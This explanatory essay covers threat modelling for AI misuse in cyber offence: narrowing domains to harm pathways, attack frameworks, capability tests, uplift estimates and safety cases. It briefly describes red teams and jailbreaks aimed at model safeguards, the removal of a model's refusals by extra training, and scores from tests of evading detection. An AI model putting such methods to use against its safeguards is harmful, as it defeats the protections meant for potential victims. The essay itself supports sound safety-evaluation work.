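# From broad misuse domains to specific harm pathways: threat modelling with dangerous capability evaluations

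## Misuse risk, capability tests and the step between them

In the study of AI risk, misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) adds that the harm is against the developer's intent, and distinguishes misuse from honest mistakes by the system and from cases where the system itself is the adversary. AI companies and government institutes sort misuse into broad domains of harm, such as cyber offence or biological weapons. They also run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, the tasks that such harm requires. Threat modelling is the step between the domain and a decision about releasing a model, in which specialists work out who could cause which harms, and how.

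A misuse domain is too broad to work with directly. "Cyber offence", for example, covers both a clumsy scam email and a state's attack on a power grid. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analyses over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the uses it lists range from inventing company profiles to reverse engineering the software that detects intruders. A developer who tried to test for all of these uses would have no clear point at which to stop. Guarding against all of them is no easier, because attackers and defenders need much of the same help, such as finding the weak point in a program. Nobody can give a single figure for the domain's expected damage either, because the estimate needs a count of attackers, a chance of success and a loss per success, and these differ enormously between scams and sabotage.

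*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes threat modelling as moving from a broad category, such as cyber offence, to a more specific pathway to harm, such as writing a computer virus. The results of dangerous capability evaluations guide the choice of pathway. Once specialists understand the most plausible threats, they can use them to design a dataset of harmful requests for testing the model's safeguards and an uplift model, which is a calculation of how much the AI system adds to the expected harm.

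Clymer and colleagues give no procedure for narrowing a domain to a specific pathway because, they say, it differs from domain to domain. Their example, "writing a computer virus", is still rather wide. It names only an activity, while a full pathway also states who acts, against what target and with what loss. Elsewhere, the paper specifies the actor as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A fuller version of the example might be a low-skilled criminal who uses a model to write malware and extort a small firm. Parts of the paper's supporting argument concern novices developing pathogens, so the computer virus illustrates a method meant for any domain.

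In order, the work runs like this:

1. Name the domain.
2. List candidate pathways within it.
3. Run capability tests on the model.
4. Choose the pathway, or the few pathways, that the results make most plausible.
5. Build a dataset of harmful requests for that pathway and test the safeguards with it.
6. Build an uplift model for the same pathway and feed it the test results.
7. Decide whether to release the model, strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.
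8. Revise when attackers, models or safeguards change.

The work is less linear than the list suggests, because nobody can pick the tasks in step 3 without some pathway in mind. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore start from real cases, reduce them to seven typical attack chains, look for the hard stages in each, and only then devise tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also moves from risk models to test tasks to results. Shah and colleagues point out that a threshold such as helping an amateur build a dangerous bioweapon is too abstract to test until someone has decided which weapons count and how much help is too much, which takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling".

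None of this contradicts Clymer and colleagues if threat modelling and testing are repeated in turn. A rough set of pathways guides the choice of tests, and the results change how those pathways are ranked. This process misses any pathway that nobody imagined, because nobody tests for it. Goemans and colleagues address this by treating novel attacks separately from conventional ones and relying on monitoring after release to catch the novel ones.

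### Threat modelling, in computer security and for AI misuse

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes threat modelling for AI as adapted from cybersecurity and national security. The problem in AI differs a good deal from the one in ordinary computer security, where the modeller starts from a known system, such as a hospital's network. That system has an owner, a list of things worth stealing and a limited number of ways in, any of which the owner can close.

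A threat modeller at an AI company starts from a general-purpose tool. Anyone with an account could be an attacker, and the targets are other people's systems, which the company cannot patch. The company does control what help its model gives, and to whom. Shah and colleagues describe threat actors and their motives, as security professionals usually do, and also assess what the AI system would offer each actor. Criminals extorted small firms before language models existed, so the assessment focuses on the difference the model makes beyond search engines and other existing tools. People in the field call this difference uplift, and they call the risk without the model's help the baseline.

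The modeller has to define a system boundary because none is given. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write down their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, the level of the actors, and which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope.

### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

Most of the vocabulary for cyber pathways comes from two computer security frameworks. The older is the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin developed at the defence company Lockheed Martin and described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They designed it to defend against well-funded, trained intruders who run campaigns lasting years, but the small-firm extortion also passes through its seven stages. In reconnaissance, the criminal picks a victim and learns about it. In weaponisation, the criminal prepares the malicious program, and in delivery,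 sends it to the victim. In exploitation, a weakness lets the program run, and in installation, the program gains a lasting foothold. In command and control, the criminal steers the program remotely. In actions on objectives, the criminal carries out the purpose of the attack, in this case locking the firm's files and demanding money.

ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is a catalogue of behaviour that analysts have observed in real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access or carrying data out, and techniques, which are methods of reaching those goals, such as sending an email attachment aimed at a particular person. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers enterprise systems, and the release adds techniques that involve AI. Older papers list 14 tactics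 because they predate MITRE's split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which appears in its *Updates* (2026) for April.

The practical difference between the frameworks is that the Kill Chain has ordered phases, while ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and need not all occur in one intrusion. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* draws this distinction and describes the two as complementary. Several writers on AI risk still prefer ATT&CK. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the Kill Chain an idealised description that real attackers do not always follow, and warns that it may be too simple for the variety of AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) chooses ATT&CK because its larger set of categories fits both a beginner's attack of a few steps and a state's long campaign.

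The same work makes a point on which much later modelling depends: to succeed in an attack, an actor must succeed at every step of it. The chance of the whole is then the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked:

P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of three steps and a 10 per cent chance at a fourth. The attack succeeds about 7 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to about 8 per cent. If the model instead raises the chance at the hard step to 50 per cent, the total rises to about 36 per cent. Help with the hard step matters far more because that step is the bottleneck. The formula suits a single attempt along a fixed route, but real attackers can retry and change plans.

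Neither framework contains the values of p, which depend on the actor and on the help available. Capability tests are one source of evidence about these values. Comparing existing tests with the stages also shows which stages are undertested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system), where AI models showed significant potential.

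### Kinds of capability test

Testers cannot let a model attack a real firm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe and gradable stand-ins for the real steps. In cyber offence the most familiar proxy is the capture-the-flag task. The model works in an isolated environment and must break into a deliberately weak system, or solve some other security puzzle, to recover a hidden token called the flag, which makes grading simple. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the model receives an explicit objective, which a real attacker often lacks, and that solutions to public challenges may have been in its training data. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the training-data problem by using 50 unpublished challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that much stronger ones have since overtaken, solved 11 of them, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the twelve hard ones. The result is a clear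 enough measure of skill, but it does not show whether small firms face more extortion, and Rodriguez and colleagues stress how far such scores are from practical decisions.

A cyber range is a more elaborate test, in which the model has to string together many steps in a simulated network, such as moving from one machine to another and gaining higher privileges. This comes closer to a whole pathway, though the Forum notes that the simulated network may have no defenders.

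Knowledge tests consist of multiple-choice or open questions. They are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, until the questions leak into training data or the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. Assessments of biological risk rely on such indirect evidence more than assessments of cyber offence do. A tester can build a fake company for a model to attack, but, as Shah and colleagues observe, nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with AI help can make a biological weapon. Testers can check whether the model helps someone pass a written test on part of the process, but passing that test is far from making a weapon.

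Human uplift trials test how much an AI system helps people do a task. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with either the system or ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well each group does. These trials measure uplift more directly than the other three kinds of test. Shah and colleagues consider them most useful when other proxies leave it unclear how much a model would help a given actor.

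### Safeguards and the safety case

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that answers all requests. This is the pre-mitigation model, the system before the developer applies safeguards. Shah and colleagues also support testing without safeguards because someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can remove its refusals with a little extra training.

Safeguards are measures that make it harder for users to get harmful help from a model. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers (automatic filters) on requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the other safeguards. A red team, a group with an incentive to defeat the safeguards, then tries to extract the harmful help. The red team's test measures how hard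 that help is to obtain, while a capability evaluation measures how much help the model can give.

Developers can gather such results into a safety case. Shah and colleagues, following the UK Ministry of Defence, define this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. Goemans and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim near the top is broad, for example that the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers. Arguments break it into narrower claims that a test can support directly, such as that the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. Each argument depends on an assumption. Splitting cyber risk into several risk models assumes that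 the list is complete, and replacing "bad at finding vulnerabilities" with "fails this task suite" assumes that the suite resembles real vulnerability-finding work.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest safety case, in which the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this with evidence that the system has not crossed a series of capability red lines. Clymer and colleagues consider systems for which this inability argument fails. They assume that capability tests have confirmed meaningful uplift along a chosen pathway, and argue that safeguards keep the risk below a set threshold. Their argument depends on the choice of pathway, because the developer has to show that the dataset is representative of requests for help with that pathway and that the uplift model does not underestimate its risk. If the developer chose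 the wrong pathway, the dataset and the uplift model could both be sound and the conclusion still false.

The choice also doesn't stay right indefinitely. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper by the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in it, treats a safety case as continuing work, to be revised as new pathways or clever jailbreaks appear. It adds that a revision may also be needed because the parts of a pathway that don't involve AI get easier. If collecting a ransom became simpler, the small-firm extortion would grow more dangerous with no change to the model, and the old uplift estimate would no longer hold.

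## What a specific pathway is, and how candidates are chosen

Goemans and colleagues define a pathway, which they call a risk model, by its threat actor (the person or group who attacks), harm vector (how they attack) and target (the person, organisation or system they attack). Their main example is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. In the small-firm extortion example, the actor is a low-skilled criminal, the vector is malware that locks the firm's files until it pays, and the target is the firm.

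The vector needs a stricter definition than this, because developing malware, which Goemans and colleagues list as a vector, harms nobody unless the malware is deployed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by researchers at SaferAI, defines the vector as the sequence of events by which the actor turns a threat into harm. By that definition, the criminal's vector runs from choosing the firm to demanding the ransom, and writing the malware is one event in it.

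By this definition, "writing a computer virus", the example from Clymer and colleagues, is only one step in a pathway, because it covers weaponisation but leaves out the actor, the delivery route and the victim. These omissions matter because a model's help with this step makes more difference to some actors than to others. A teenager who cannot program might be unable to start without the model, while an intelligence service already employs people who write malware. The damage also varies, from a nuisance on a few home computers to a hospital that cannot treat its patients.

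A pathway is narrower than a domain, which contains many pathways. It also differs from a capability, such as skill at writing malware, which is a property of the model and can be used in many pathways.

The three-part definition does not list the size of the damage separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends writing scenarios that name the actor, the vulnerabilities exploited, the techniques, the kill-chain stages and the estimated impact. An uplift model needs the estimated impact because two attacks by the same kind of actor on the same kind of target can cost the victims very different sums.

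### How much detail a pathway needs

A pathway that is too coarse hides differences that affect the decision. Goemans and colleagues define a soft target as anything outside critical national infrastructure, which puts a village bakery in the same class as a software company with its own security staff. If a modeller writes only "ransomware against a soft target", testers don't know which defences the attacker has to beat or how hard to make the tasks. Any damage estimate also averages over victims who have little in common. The SaferAI team split ransomware by firm size because they wanted to know whether AI helps attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims, which a single ransomware pathway could not have shown.

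Too much detail has its own costs. The traditional tool for fine-grained modelling is the attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the different series of steps that would reach it. The SaferAI team considered building a tree for one typical network and treating it as representative of all networks of that kind. They rejected the idea for three reasons:

- One network cannot show how AI's help varies across the many different networks that organisations run.
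- Data on attacks is sparse at the level of a particular network set-up.
- Experts would have to estimate so many probabilities, with so many dependencies between them, that the task might be impossible, and the finished model might fit its few data points better than it fits reality.

Estimation takes a lot of work even when the model is less detailed. The team's model of ransomware against a small firm has ten factors, and they wanted each one estimated at five levels of AI capability. Every expert therefore had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason, and then go through a second round.

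They usually worked at the level of ATT&CK's tactics, but split a tactic into techniques where AI would help differently with each one. They left a tactic whole where the step nearly always succeeds anyway, because more detail would hardly change the result, or where nobody knows how the actor would proceed. State attackers, for example, gain their first access to a network in ways that are often secret or highly varied, so a list of techniques would be speculation. The level of detail can therefore vary between steps of the same pathway.

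The Frontier Model Forum advises naming the vulnerabilities, which is more detailed than this. That detail is useful for the Forum's purposes, such as checking whether automated safety systems catch a specific, plausible attack. It is less suitable for a numerical model, because a vendor may soon patch the vulnerability, and the estimate would then describe an attack that no longer works.

### Crossing actors, targets and vectors

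The SaferAI team chose pathways by listing possible actors, targets and vectors, combining them, and discarding most combinations. They dropped two other dimensions, the target's level of defence and the attacker's intent, because they reasoned that defence follows from the target and intent follows from the actor and the vector. To keep the scenarios comparable, they counted only economic harm, in US dollars, though they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including death.

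For actors they used a scale of operational capacity, published by Nevo and colleagues in 2024, that runs from amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Goemans and colleagues match three of their own actor types to the scale and give each a budget. Their OC1 actor is someone without technical training who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. Their OC4 actor is a moderately resourced state or a commercial intrusion company that spends $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation. Their OC5 actor is a state that spends $10 million to $1 billion and takes years. In SaferAI's scenarios, OC2 actors buy or steal passwords and OC3 actors run ransomware. Because the scale ranks operations, the team defines an OC3 actor as one who carries out operations of at most that level.

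The team grouped the sectors on American and British critical infrastructure lists into four types of target: organisations with money or valuable data, targets of interest to foreign states, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. For vectors, they started with the seven attack types of Rodriguez and colleagues but found that these did not describe whole attacks. Phishing, for instance, is only one step. They worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller sequences, such as ransomware that enters through an application open to the internet.

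Five actor levels and four target types already make 20 pairs, and even seven vectors would turn those into 140 combinations. The team reduced them with four filters:

1. They favoured scenarios that have been common in the past.
2. They removed unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist's attack on critical infrastructure.
3. They kept only those in which they expected AI to give more than negligible help, by raising the chance of success, increasing the number of attacks or bringing better-defended targets within reach.
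4. They removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained.

| No. | Actor | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Organisation with money or valuable data | Deceiving staff, including fraud by business email |
| 2 | OC2 | Organisation with money or valuable data | Buying stolen login details, then stealing data and extorting the owner |
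| 3 | OC2 | Organisation with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing malware, by a broker of network access |
| 4 | OC3 | Organisation with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| 5 | OC3 | Small firm | Ransomware through an internet-facing application, with double extortion |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firm | Ransomware through an internet-facing application, with double extortion |
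| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure site | Moving from office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure site | Moving from office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| 9 | OC5 | Target of interest to foreign states | Malware that keeps changing its form, used to steal data |

Scenario 5, ransomware against a small firm, illustrates how the filters work. It passes the first easily, and the team gives ransomware against corporations as an example of an attack that has been common. It is realistic, because groups at level OC3 can carry it out without AI. AI could plausibly bring in more attackers or make each attack likelier to succeed, which satisfies the third filter. The fourth might seem to rule it out, since scenario 6 differs only in the size of the firm. The team kept both on purpose, and did the same with the small and large infrastructure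 sites in scenarios 7 and 8, to explore whether AI lowers the barrier to attacking larger targets. (In double extortion, the attackers lock the victim's files and also steal a copy, so that they can threaten to publish it.)

The table does not include the low-skilled criminal from the small-firm extortion example. Scenario 5 has the same kind of target and a similar vector, but its actor is an OC3 group, two levels above an amateur. The only scenario with an amateur (OC1) is deception by email. An estimate for the OC3 group would not apply to the amateur, because the group already knows how to run the attack and may mainly gain speed, while the amateur may gain the ability to do it at all.

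The realism filter also shaped the table. Weaker actors attack businesses, and infrastructure and state secrets appear only with OC4 and OC5 actors. This is a fair picture of attacks without AI, but one of the changes people most fear from AI is that weak actors could hit strong targets. Goemans and colleagues build their template around such a case, a technical non-expert who attacks critical infrastructure. The SaferAI team removed a similar case before anyone could assess whether AI had made it realistic. Their paired scenarios partly address this by increasing the size of the target while keeping the actor the same. Transport and emergency services, one of the four target types, drop out of the table.

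### Starting from recorded attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from cases. They drew on the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, incident data from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, and a database of significant cyber events from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. They compare their collection to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation. They propose estimating how much each new AI model lowers the cost of the attacks in the collection.

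They chose the contents of the basket by how common an attack is, how severe its effects are and how likely AI is to help with it. SaferAI's filters include the first and last of these but have no test of severity. Seven archetypes came out:

- phishing, which tricks people into opening a malicious link or file or giving away a password
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
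- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which uses a website's input fields to reach the database behind it
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages

Under the three-part definition, these are vectors or parts of vectors. SQL injection gets an attacker into a database, but the term doesn't specify who wanted the data or what the loss was. Estimating the risk requires adding an actor and a target.

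Rodriguez and colleagues next did a bottleneck analysis to find the stages of each attack that hold attackers back. They considered the time, effort and knowledge that each stage requires, and how easily an attacker can repeat it across many victims. They used Mandiant's records to list the bottlenecks for each archetype. The malware list has five entries, from developing the program to communicating with it once it is in place. These cover most of the attack, so the list alone narrows the choice very little.

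They then checked the bottlenecks with a survey. They picked 13 attacks since 2010 with exceptionally high impact, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated, phase by phase, how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat them without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars, at $500,000 a year, and counted any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost as a bottleneck. Weaponisation and reconnaissance were the most common bottlenecks, making up on average about 36 and 19 per cent of the cost. In the large data breaches, costs were spread more evenly across the phases.

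These figures are useful for the attacks the experts studied, but they reveal little about the extortion of a small firm, because a novice may give up at a step that a Google specialist could finish in an hour. The survey also measures cost rather than difficulty, and most attempts can fail at a step that costs little to try.

With the bottlenecks identified, the researchers selected 50 challenges from an unpublished library from the company Pattern Labs, so that each one tests at least one bottleneck skill. Some require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a single service or machine. Others require it to operate without setting off detection software, or to reach a broader goal in a simulated network.

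### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so it cannot exceed the chance at the weakest step. In a hypothetical five-step attack, the actor might have a 90 per cent chance at four steps and a 5 per cent chance at the fifth. The attack would then succeed about 3.3 per cent of the time. If a model raised the chance at the weak step to 50 per cent, the total would rise to about 33 per cent. If the model instead made the other four steps certain, the total would rise only to 5 per cent.

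This gives a modeller a way to compare candidates before any testing. A pathway deserves attention if AI could plausibly help with its weak step, and less if the weak step requires something a model cannot supply. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most stages of a cyberattack used to need skilled people, from picking the target to writing the deceptive messages, and AI threatens to replace their labour. Making a biological weapon also requires access to a laboratory, which a model cannot supply. If getting that access is an actor's weak step, a model that explains all the other steps perfectly would help little.

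The same point about labour limits what testers can learn about cyber offence by searching for a single bottleneck. Suppose an actor has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five steps. The chance of completing all five is again about 3 per cent, but no step is harder than the others. A model that makes one step certain raises the overall chance to only about 6 per cent, while a model that helps modestly with every step, raising each to 70 per cent, brings it to 17 per cent. Testers who looked only for a large improvement at one step would miss the second model's effect.

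Attackers can also try repeatedly. One with a 3.3 per cent chance of success who targets 20 similar firms has roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A model that reduces the effort each attempt takes can therefore increase the harm without affecting the weak step. Rodriguez and colleagues call this throughput uplift and distinguish it from capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks.

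### Starting with the easiest pathways

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers first identify every risk model that could be unacceptable, then evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities to cause harm. If the AI system cannot enable even these, they argue, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. Where this holds, a developer can clear many pathways with a few tests.

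The argument rests on the assumption that a model good enough for a hard pathway is always good enough for an easy one. This is often reasonable for a single skill, since a model that can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software can presumably find a known flaw in neglected software. But a pathway also includes an actor, and a skilled actor can supply what the model lacks, so a model that is good enough for a skilled actor on a hard pathway may not be good enough for an unskilled actor on an easy one.

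Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice has a 90 per cent chance at each of three steps in an attack and a 5 per cent chance at each of the other two. The attack then succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. If a model raises one of the weak steps to 50 per cent, the attack succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time, and a tester could fairly conclude that the novice still cannot carry it out. But for a practitioner whose only weak step is the one the model helps with, the same model raises the chance of success from 3.3 to 33 per cent. A developer that tested only the novice's pathway would find little to worry about and miss the large change in the practitioner's.

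A defender of the argument could reply that the practitioner's pathway is the easier of the two because it requires less from the model. That preserves the logic, but "easiest" then no longer means "the pathway with the least skilled actor". The developer would have to work out what each actor needs from the model before knowing where to start, which is most of the threat modelling that the shortcut was meant to save.

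The evidence on who gains most from AI is thin. In the SaferAI team's estimates, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' risk frameworks concentrate on low-skilled actors and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded ones, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. It suggests that skilled actors may get less immediate value from AI tools. Even so, a small gain for a skilled actor can matter more than a large gain for a novice. An actor with a 90 per cent chance at each of the five steps succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and a model that makes one step certain adds only about 7 percentage points. The novice in the first example, with a single weak step, gained about 30 points. But if the skilled actor's attack does 100 times as much damage, the smaller gain adds over 20 times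 as much expected harm.

The template makes help to skilled actors harder to notice in two ways. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an actor to the level of a higher tier on their seven-tier list. Well-resourced nation states are already in the top tier, so no AI system could count as uplifting them. The definition also leaves out help that lets an actor attack ten times as often while staying in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that also covers larger-scale and more frequent attacks.

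The other feature concerns elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. Under the template, testers can use limited elicitation when the actor is unsophisticated but should do more when the actor is skilled. This is sensible for each pathway on its own, since a novice will not build special software around the model or train it on private data. But it makes results on easy pathways weaker evidence about hard ones. A model that fails with a novice's simple prompts may succeed with the tools and training that a state would add, so the developer needs to elicit the model's full ability before drawing any conclusion about the harder pathways.

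The inference also helps only when a model fails on the easiest pathways, which gives the developer some reason to worry less about the rest. If the model succeeds, the inference doesn't show which pathway to examine next. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically start instead with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and work back to the scenarios that could produce them. They study precedents such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, and they consult experts and hold workshops. This takes more work, but it keeps attention on skilled actors and gives a developer other pathways to examine after the model has passed the easy tests.

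### Attacks that the record and the experts miss

Much of the evidence for choosing candidates comes from past attacks, and the record of those attacks is incomplete in predictable ways. The SaferAI team point out that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they noticed. Goemans and colleagues add that governments keep some methods secret for national security, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. Rodriguez and colleagues take their data on AI misuse from the use of Google's own Gemini models by known advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled and well-funded attackers. This data is probably a better guide to what such groups want from AI than to what a small-time extortionist wants, or to how people use other companies'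 models.

Even a complete record would only describe the attacks that were worth carrying out at the old costs. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), attackers have relied on generic ways of making money, such as ransomware, because tailoring an attack to each victim was too expensive. An AI agent that can go through a victim's documents, images and audio could look for whatever is most valuable, and do so for many victims at once. Nobody can check this forecast against historical data, but if it is right, a kind of attack with almost no history would become common, and a filter that favours past prevalence would have removed it.

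Attackers also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The SaferAI team give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which was once well known for double extortion but increasingly steals data without encrypting the files. If other groups did the same, scenarios 5 and 6 in the table would need a new vector.

For attacks without precedent, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, and they name two ways it could fail. Harm might spread faster than the people monitoring can notice and respond, and they may not see in time what users do with a model that anyone can download. Developers also have strong incentives to avoid the most drastic response, shutting the model down or withdrawing it from the market. A developer who relies on monitoring to justify gaps in the list of pathways needs to address both ways monitoring could fail.

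Filtering by expected uplift raises a different problem, because experts have to judge how much AI would help before anyone has tested it. Rodriguez and colleagues reduce the guesswork by basing that judgement partly on records of misuse and earlier capability tests. The SaferAI experts' expectations did not always match the team's own later estimates, which showed no uplift from the AI systems of the time in two of the nine scenarios. Keeping a scenario in which AI doesn't help only wastes some work, but dropping one in which it would have helped is a mistake that is much harder to discover, because nobody then builds a test or a model for it. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to revise the key assumptions of their threat models when new capability results come in, but they can do this for a dropped scenario only if someone recorded why it was dropped.

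## What capability test results say about a pathway

Capability tests help a developer find out which candidate pathways its model makes more dangerous, but each test yields only a score on an artificial task. Using that score to judge a pathway, such as a criminal extorting a small firm, requires several assumptions. Goemans and colleagues spell out these assumptions for the inability argument, in which a developer claims that the model could not give attackers meaningful help even without safeguards.

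### The inability argument

In one example, a technical non-expert attacks critical infrastructure, and the developer has to show that the model does not raise this actor to the next tier, cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them.

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The proxy tasks resemble the real steps closely enough that a model able to help with those steps would do well on the tasks.
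2. The pass mark reflects the skill of real actors, so a model that scores below it would not lift a non-expert to apprentice level.
3. The testers brought out everything in the model that an attacker on this pathway could bring out.
4. The model scored below the pass mark on both sets of tasks.
5. Therefore the model does not help the non-expert enough to make this pathway a concern.

The fourth line is a test result, and the three above it are judgements about the test. If any of those judgements is wrong, the conclusion may be false even if the score is accurate.

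### How closely a proxy task resembles the real step

Goemans and colleagues name two ways the choice of tasks can mislead. Evaluators may prefer tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release it. Testing skills separately may also fail to show what a model can do when it combines them. They propose that evaluators have outsiders check the choice of tasks, follow a shared standard for designing them, and ask experts whether the tasks predict success in real attacks. Evaluators can also use the test results to forecast how the model will do in untested conditions, and then check the forecast. Outside checks are a reasonable answer to biased selection but do less to address combined skills, which call for longer tests.

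The scores that Rodriguez and colleagues published for Gemini 2.0 Flash in March 2025 illustrate how much a result depends on the form of the task. The model succeeded in 16 per cent of 1,270 runs. According to the paper's text, it solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (The paper's table of successes implies the slightly different count given earlier, 11 challenges, including one hard one.)

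The researchers also grouped the results by skill. The model solved 40 per cent of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30 per cent of those on malware development, but only 11 per cent of those on reconnaissance and 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on the operational security challenges because they seldom required a long series of commands with no syntax errors, which were among its most common failures. The higher score may therefore not mean that the model was most useful for pathways that depend on stealth.

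One stealth task, in which the model had to encrypt a large file system without setting off a program that watches for suspicious processes, closely resembles the last stage of the small-firm extortion. The model succeeded in 44 per cent of runs when it had full information about how the detection worked, and in 10 per cent when it had none. A criminal who attacks an unfamiliar firm usually lacks that information, so the 10 per cent figure is the better proxy. A test suite that contained only the full-information version would have produced a score more than four times as high.

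Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a numerical check on proxies. Researchers would describe every task along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two tasks are. Before extending a proxy result to the dangerous task, they would check that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Under the suggested standard, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation in results on those tasks unexplained. Researchers can also run this check only on safe tasks, so extending the result to the dangerous task remains a judgement, and one that requires more extrapolation in biology than in cyber offence.

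### Pass marks and the people behind them

A model's score means little without knowing how well people would do without the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how technical non-experts and apprentices perform on the same tasks with only internet search to help them. But study volunteers have different motives from real attackers and work under different practical constraints, so their scores may not match. Goemans and colleagues would add expert estimates to the experiments, but they accept that the lack of reliable data on human performance makes an inability argument less credible.

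The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its tasks by the experience they call for. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill:

| Level | Typical background | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical, with little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
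| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The levels make a score easier to interpret, but people still have to judge how hard each task is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute has timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

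Even with an accurate baseline, testing a model alone does not directly measure how much a person would gain from using it. A model that solves apprentice-level challenges might be of little use to a novice who cannot set it up or notice when it goes wrong, and a model that fails them alone might still be good enough for someone who can correct its mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should measure what people can do with a model instead of judging the model's output. They point out that red-team exercises end once harmful content appears. The testers rarely check whether anyone could act on that content, or could have found it with a search engine. Google asked experts to judge the accuracy of its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts did not measure how much the answers would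 help a novice.

To the two groups of a human uplift trial, Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, the AI system working alone, which reveals whether a participant contributed anything or just passed on the model's work. They express the result as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

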